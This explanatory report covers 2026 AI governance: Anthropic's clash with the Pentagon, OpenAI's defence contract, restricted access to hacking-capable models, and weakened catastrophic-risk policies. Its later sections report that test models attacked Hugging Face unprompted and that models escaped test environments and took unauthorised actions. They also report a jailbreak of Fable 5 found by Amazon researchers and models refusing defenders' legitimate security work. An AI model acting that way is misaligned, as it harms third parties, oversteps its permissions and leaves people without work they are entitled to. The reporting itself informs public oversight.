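Most customers who dislike Anthropic's usage rules can only buy from someone else, but the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had more power. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government told every federal agency to stop using Claude and labelled the company a risk to national security. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

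### The 2025 contracts

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though OpenAI's came with only $2 million up front (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a lawsuit. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to forecast the dangers of their own products.

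American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. Its usage rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon did not object to the bans at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

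### Who should set the limits?

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. For example, an agency could combine location records, purchases and social media posts, each legal to obtain, into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its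 user intended.

According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the Pentagon replied that it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint answer to voters, Congress and the courts, whereas Amodei answers mainly to Anthropic's board. The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, said in court papers that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, no commander could sensibly rely on the arrangement.

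The Pentagon's argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage rules. The argument is also weaker where Congress has passed no law, because the government's own lawyers then largely decide what is lawful, and judges rarely review secret programmes.

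Anthropic had more authority on weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough for a task, but how closely a democracy should watch its citizens is a political question. Even on surveillance, Anthropic was only declining to supply a tool. The Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

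### From the ultimatum to the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

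| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic began cases in a federal court in California and in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
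| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction against the measures challenged there |
| 2 April | The government appealed against the injunction |
| 27 August | Lin ruled that the presidential ban, Hegseth's ban and the designation under one of the laws were unlawful |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

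The two sides kept talking after the designation. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here". Lin took this as a sign that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and it did not cover the second designation. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) reported that the department considered its ban still in force.

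### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She based that conclusion partly on Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which attacked Anthropic's politics and "arrogance".

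The D.C. Circuit considered a 2018 law that also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised.

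Anthropic can't change a model it has already delivered, but it could train the next one to refuse certain military tasks, so what the majority fears is possible in principle. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and the papers before Lin did not explain why those tests would miss the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop deception by "nefarious actors". She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The most serious consequence of the case for other developers is that an openly negotiated contract term could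 now get a supplier excluded.

The D.C. Circuit had not announced a rehearing by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant one because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling removes the wider ban on sales to civilian agencies and on contractors' other business, but The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the government intends to appeal.

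Replacing Claude took the Pentagon longer than planned. In early March, its chief information officer ordered the whole department to remove Claude within 180 days, or by about the start of September. On 11 September, officials were still preparing to move the last classified work off it by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### What OpenAI agreed to

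OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Sam Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the deal has stronger protections than Anthropic's original contract had, and lists three uses OpenAI would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match the uses Anthropic refused.

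| | Anthropic's rules for Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military and intelligence uses | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
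| Technical controls | A monitor that scores prompts for risk, but cannot block them or show Anthropic the scores | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Where the model runs | On systems where Anthropic has no access to it | Only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones |
| Developer's staff | No part in the Pentagon's safety evaluations beyond answering requests | Engineers with security clearance work with the military |

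OpenAI's contract is weaker than its public promise about weapons. The company says that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it published applies only where existing rules require human control. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and high-level review of many such weapons but doesn't ban them. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to current law and policy even if the government changes them later. The published wording gives a date for the weapons directive but not for most of the other laws and policies, so this protection is less clear than the company suggests.

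The technical controls are an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement. A filter can stop a forbidden request, while a contractual ban works only if the customer obeys it or the supplier discovers a breach. The war with Iran shows how hard it can be for a supplier to know how its tools are used. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that American forces had used Claude there for tasks including target identification. When asked whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed schoolchildren, Amodei said he did not know.

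OpenAI's cloud-only restriction is a weaker safeguard than its filters. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device. That is probably true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets before the drone takes off. Filters also have trouble detecting surveillance, because an analyst can split a large search into many small questions that each look harmless.

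Nobody outside the government and OpenAI can check how well these controls work. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the contract papers that The Intercept obtained. In earlier drafts, the Pentagon also requested "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the final contract has no such provision.

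### The March amendment

The first version of OpenAI's contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which implied that some monitoring was acceptable. After a few days of criticism, OpenAI published new wording on 2 March. It bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including tracking that uses personal data the government buys from companies. This is a considerable improvement, since purchased data was an obvious gap in the original. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) could not use its services without a new agreement.

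Some former officials doubted the new terms. One told The Intercept that the word "intentional" could excuse a great deal. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the contract excluded the NSA, because the military would need analysis from such agencies in the war with Iran. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the two sides had not yet signed the revision. In September, OpenAI said its signed agreement reflected all three of its limits, but it did not publish the full text.

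The D.C. Circuit's decision may make those limits harder to enforce. Judge Katsas and his colleague accepted that a supplier able to stop its model from doing authorised work could be a supply-chain risk. OpenAI has more power to do this than Anthropic ever had, because it runs filters on a live service. If it blocked a military request that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI was a supply-chain risk too. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, which was generous to a rival but also in OpenAI's own interest.

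### The terms Google and xAI accepted

Google and xAI accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil before OpenAI did and removed some of the restrictions built into their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI also accepted the clause but supplied the ordinary ChatGPT with its standard protections. Google and xAI later agreed to work on classified networks as well. None of the Google and xAI documents that The Intercept received had an oversight section like OpenAI's, though the government had not yet released the documents for their classified deals.

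All three of Anthropic's main competitors accepted the Pentagon's basic demand, although their businesses are very different, so customer mix explains little of this result. Google dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025, so competition for military work and changing political attitudes are better explanations.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The 2025 contract was worth little to Anthropic. Spread evenly over two years, it would have brought in at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

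The wider measures were far more dangerous to Anthropic. In the days after Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies stopped using Claude or began to phase it out. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to predict severe losses because it was seeking an injunction, but the government did not dispute that contractors were reconsidering their use of Claude.

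Hegseth's announcement, read literally, barred companies that supply the Pentagon from buying anything from Anthropic, so a defence manufacturer could not even have used Claude for customer service. At the hearing before the injunction, the government conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for non-Pentagon work (*Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). This saved many of Anthropic's sales, but a contractor that prefers a single AI supplier for all its staff still has a good reason to drop Claude altogether.

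The dispute seems to have helped Anthropic among consumers. Claude became the top free app in Apple's American App Store at the end of February. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Anthropic also reported that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Part of that growth came before the dispute, and Anthropic had run a Super Bowl campaign only three weeks earlier. Many people who delete an app in protest later return to it.

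Anthropic would not have needed many new customers to replace the contract. At $20 a month, it would have taken

$100 million ÷ $240 = about 417,000 subscribers

to match the most it could have earned from the contract in a year, ignoring the cost of serving them. Replacing billions of dollars in lost business sales would have taken millions of subscribers.

Anthropic's total revenue still grew fast, so other customers easily made up for what it lost. Sales might have grown even faster without the dispute, particularly to government. But the limits probably cost Anthropic little overall, and the publicity may have brought in more revenue than the lost military work would have.

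Amodei could not have known that on 26 February. Hegseth had already threatened to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon, its affiliates and every other agency, and accepting his terms would have avoided the immediate danger. The refusal is therefore better evidence of the company's values than its advertising pledge or its age limit, which required almost no sacrifice from the start. Staff pressure may also have contributed. Those values had limits, since Anthropic weakened its framework for catastrophic risks in the same month.

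Anthropic could afford to refuse because it sells to thousands of businesses. A company that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon could hardly have rejected the "all lawful uses" terms, whatever its founders believed. Yet a broad customer base would not have been enough if Hegseth had enforced his ban literally. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic much of the computing power that Claude runs on, and both also work for the US military. If they had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the military, Anthropic might have been unable to serve any of its customers. The injunction and the government's concession in court removed that threat within a month.

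## Who may buy the models with the strongest hacking abilities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. This restricted who could buy the model, whereas the company's dispute with the Pentagon was over limits on what one customer could do with Claude. OpenAI later restricted access to the hacking abilities of its own strongest models in a similar way.

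Choosing customers can work as a safety measure because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in. The two requests may look identical, in which case the developer can learn more from who is asking than from the request itself.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos together with a programme for defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Mythos could also write working attacks, often without human help.

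Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models, possibly without safeguards, and wanted to give the owners of important software time to fix security flaws first. In June it put the likely gap before others caught up at 6 to 12 months. It also said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release.

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the ability to write working attacks set Mythos apart from earlier models. This supports Anthropic's caution, because attackers have to exploit a flaw, while defenders can often repair it as soon as someone finds it.

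### How Project Glasswing chose its members

The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and two large security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 members to Project Glasswing from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and that for most members, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements.

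These criteria are sensible, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied them. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, an average of about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so members. Once that ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that help secure open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain.

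### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to general users with safeguards against hacking. Glasswing members got the same underlying model without those safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival's model. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request they flag, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, which frustrated biologists and security researchers.

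Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on many kinds of request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic also began keeping all requests to these models, including those from businesses, for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It acknowledged that this had "real costs for us with customers". Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so the rule is better evidence of a safety motive than limits on hobbyists would be.

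Anthropic's secret limit on Fable 5's usefulness for AI research was harder to defend. The company dropped the policy a day after launch, when researchers accused it of sabotage, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Such a limit might slow dangerous research, but it might also slow Anthropic's competitors, and users could not judge it because it was secret.

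### The US export-control order

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

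The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but several of those models were publicly available, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim.

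The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security.

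Nationality was a poor basis for a safety rule because the order, as written, excluded a foreign engineer defending an American hospital but not an American criminal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*), but the government had published no standard for approval. The process also worried investors and executives in the industry, who told Axios for *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

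### OpenAI's access tiers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI initially gave access to more people than Anthropic did. In April, while about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI expanded a programme that let verified security workers use a less restricted model (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)).

By August, this had become two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks on security work, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for that work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, monitoring and signed legal statements among the conditions. From September, individual members also had to use a hardware security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

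GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

- develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

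OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser and gained full control of an operating system without expert guidance. The card also reports tests by Irregular, an outside security company, in which Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware. Its predecessor solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI could perhaps have used that finding to argue for a lower rating.

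OpenAI gave a small group that included the US government access to Astra's full hacking abilities. It declined to name the other members, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). Paying ChatGPT users and API customers got the model with stronger restrictions.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General access | Fable 5, with an older model answering risky requests | Astra, which refuses some requests and has monitors that block others |
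| Access for vetted defenders | Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards | Astra with fewer blocks, through Daybreak Blue |
| How defenders got access | Anthropic selected organisations | Organisations and individuals applied, and OpenAI admitted them in phases |
| Customers' data | Anthropic kept all requests for 30 days | OpenAI kept its existing promises not to store some customers' data |

What Astra will do depends heavily on the user's tier. When OpenAI asked Astra to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, it completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The security keys matter because an attacker who takes over a vetted account can get Astra to do much more.

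OpenAI's data policy is more convenient for businesses that handle confidential material, while Anthropic's makes it easier to investigate an attack that nobody noticed at the time.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Restricting access to a model helps only if defenders use the extra time to fix flaws. By early June, Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic said that checking and fixing them had become the main difficulty.

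Repairs are especially hard for open-source projects, whose maintainers may lack the money or staff to deal with a flood of reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the company's promise in August of $35 million in free use to organisations that help these projects.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 findings and 661 patches from a project that pairs its models with human experts. Maintainers accepted 458 patches, equal to about 24% of the number of findings. These are OpenAI's own counts and cover only 65 open-source projects. The findings still needed checking, so some may not have been real flaws. But a volunteer maintainer with little time can do more with a tested patch than with another report of a problem.

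The safeguards have also kept some defenders from using the models. In July, OpenAI models that were being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no one had told them to. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Forlini's account of the incident is a good argument for vetting defenders before an emergency.

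The restrictions kept the strongest hacking tools from most attackers for several months, which was probably worthwhile. How much they helped depends on how many flaws defenders fixed in that time, and based on OpenAI's figures, fixes seem to lag well behind discoveries.

### Do scarcity and fear help sell security products?

Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, raised the possibility that restricting access was "ingenious marketing". Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its power.

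The publicity created demand. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by The Information that credited the Mythos announcement with starting a rush for AI security tools. OpenAI considers these sales a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, and held a separate event about Astra's security uses on the day it released the model. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans its enterprise customers' software. The customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give Mythos instructions, so this was also a fairly safe way to widen access.

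If Anthropic had wanted to profit from scarcity, it would have charged more for restricted models. The prices suggest otherwise.

| Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Glasswing members | $25 | $125 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Glasswing members | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | General users | $10 | $50 |
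| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 |

The restricted model cost the same as the public one in June, and the price of Mythos has fallen by 68% since April. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview, which ended the scarcity for everything except the blocked subjects.

A shortage of computing power may explain part of the April decision. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, because it didn't know whether it could meet demand. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, so Anthropic might have struggled to offer it to everyone even if the model had been harmless.

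The free use that both companies offered was good for business as well as security. Anthropic's $100 million equals about 0.6% of its third-quarter revenue, and the service probably cost less than the list price to provide. OpenAI made a more serious commitment, promising $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. That is about 5% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, though some recipients will presumably become paying customers.

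The early restrictions favoured large organisations. Safety could justify this, since fixing Microsoft's software protects many small firms that never get access to Mythos. The advantage that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained over smaller competitors is harder to justify. Anthropic reduced this problem in October by letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

Commercial pressure may be more visible in how the companies relax their safeguards. In September, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic said its new models would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions. Some users would also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had promised in June to reduce false alarms, so the timing alone doesn't show that it had become less careful. Outside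 testers could check whether the new classifiers still stop as many harmful requests.

On balance, the concern about safety looks genuine, and both companies have also found a way to make money from it. Dotan and colleagues suggest that the cautious and the ambitious staff at each company can agree on security.

### Excluding customers by ownership

In September 2025, Anthropic also barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve, such as China. Its earlier rule had depended on where the customer was located, so a Chinese group could use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore.

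Anthropic argued that China's government could force such companies to share data or help its armed forces, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's annualised revenue had only just passed $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been

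$200 million ÷ $5 billion = 4%.

That is a far larger share than the Pentagon contract or teenage subscribers would have provided. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but the rule is fairly good evidence that the company will give up sales for a principle. The rule also serves Anthropic's interests, because stopping rivals from copying Claude protects future revenue everywhere.

Ownership is a crude measure of how dangerous a customer is. The rule excludes a harmless games studio with a Chinese parent but admits a company that is 49% Chinese-owned. Ownership is still easier to check than intent, unless a customer uses a shell company to hide its owners.

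### Models with no outside customers

A developer can also keep a model to itself. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for programming and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains models it does not intend to release, so withholding Model 2 was not necessarily a safety decision.

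By November, safety had become part of the argument. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI, which had already withheld one version of Astra, said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

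The evidence supports Anthropic's reply, though the reply also suits a company that wants to sell its models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing internal tests, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. Anthropic and Meta have also reported models escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5.

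Keeping a model internal prevents outside criminals from using it, unless they steal it. But the developer still gets most of the benefits of using the model for its own research, so it has a strong reason to keep building more powerful ones. Keeping a model internal also means that fewer outsiders can find its faults, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

Internal models therefore need their own safeguards. OpenAI required Astra to pass tests of whether it stayed within its instructions before staff could use it widely. The company also encrypted the model, monitored its work, and set up alerts to people who could stop it.

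## Anthropic and OpenAI revise their catastrophic-risk rules under competition

A developer that restricts who can buy a finished model still has something to sell. Not training the next model costs much more, because customers can move to a rival that keeps going. Suppose a long pause led customers who bring in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue to switch. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose

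$17.0 billion × 4 × 0.1 = $6.8 billion a year.

That is 68 times the maximum its Pentagon contract could have brought in each year. The one-tenth figure is hypothetical but plausible, since 11% of organisations in Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey had switched their main AI supplier within a year.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety work fell behind, but withdrew the promise in February 2026 despite selling mainly to businesses. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its own rules in April 2025, yet it paused some of its most important training twice in 2026, even though it had a huge consumer audience.

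### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

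Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 but kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that lowering them would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

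Anthropic also loosened the requirements for its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, eight days before it first applied them to a model. The safeguards no longer had to stop some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change publicly, but the timing suggests that the approaching launch influenced the standard.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could automate AI research, for example, it recommends that every developer show that even its most privileged employees could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plans for that stage include central records of all critical development work and ambitious research projects on security. The company does not guarantee that these plans will meet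 the standard it recommends.

The company now sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says they are not hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

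| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own protections are at least as good overall |
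| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak protections | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, but it follows from the others and seems the most likely to occur. The first commitment lapses as soon as a rival catches up, and a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second. The promise to delay is therefore weakest in a close race, when commercial pressure to continue is strongest.

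Anthropic now requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if the company relies heavily on comparisons with other developers to justify going ahead. Normally, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The added requirement could give the trust real influence over a dangerous decision, provided the executives admit how much they are relying on the comparison.

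Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and 26 May. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of the new policy that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that clear warnings would persuade governments to act, but the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

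One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models on its own. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements easier to meet, but it argued that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

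It mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stopped, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Gan's race model gives this some support, since one developer slowing down alone achieved much less than a shared limit.

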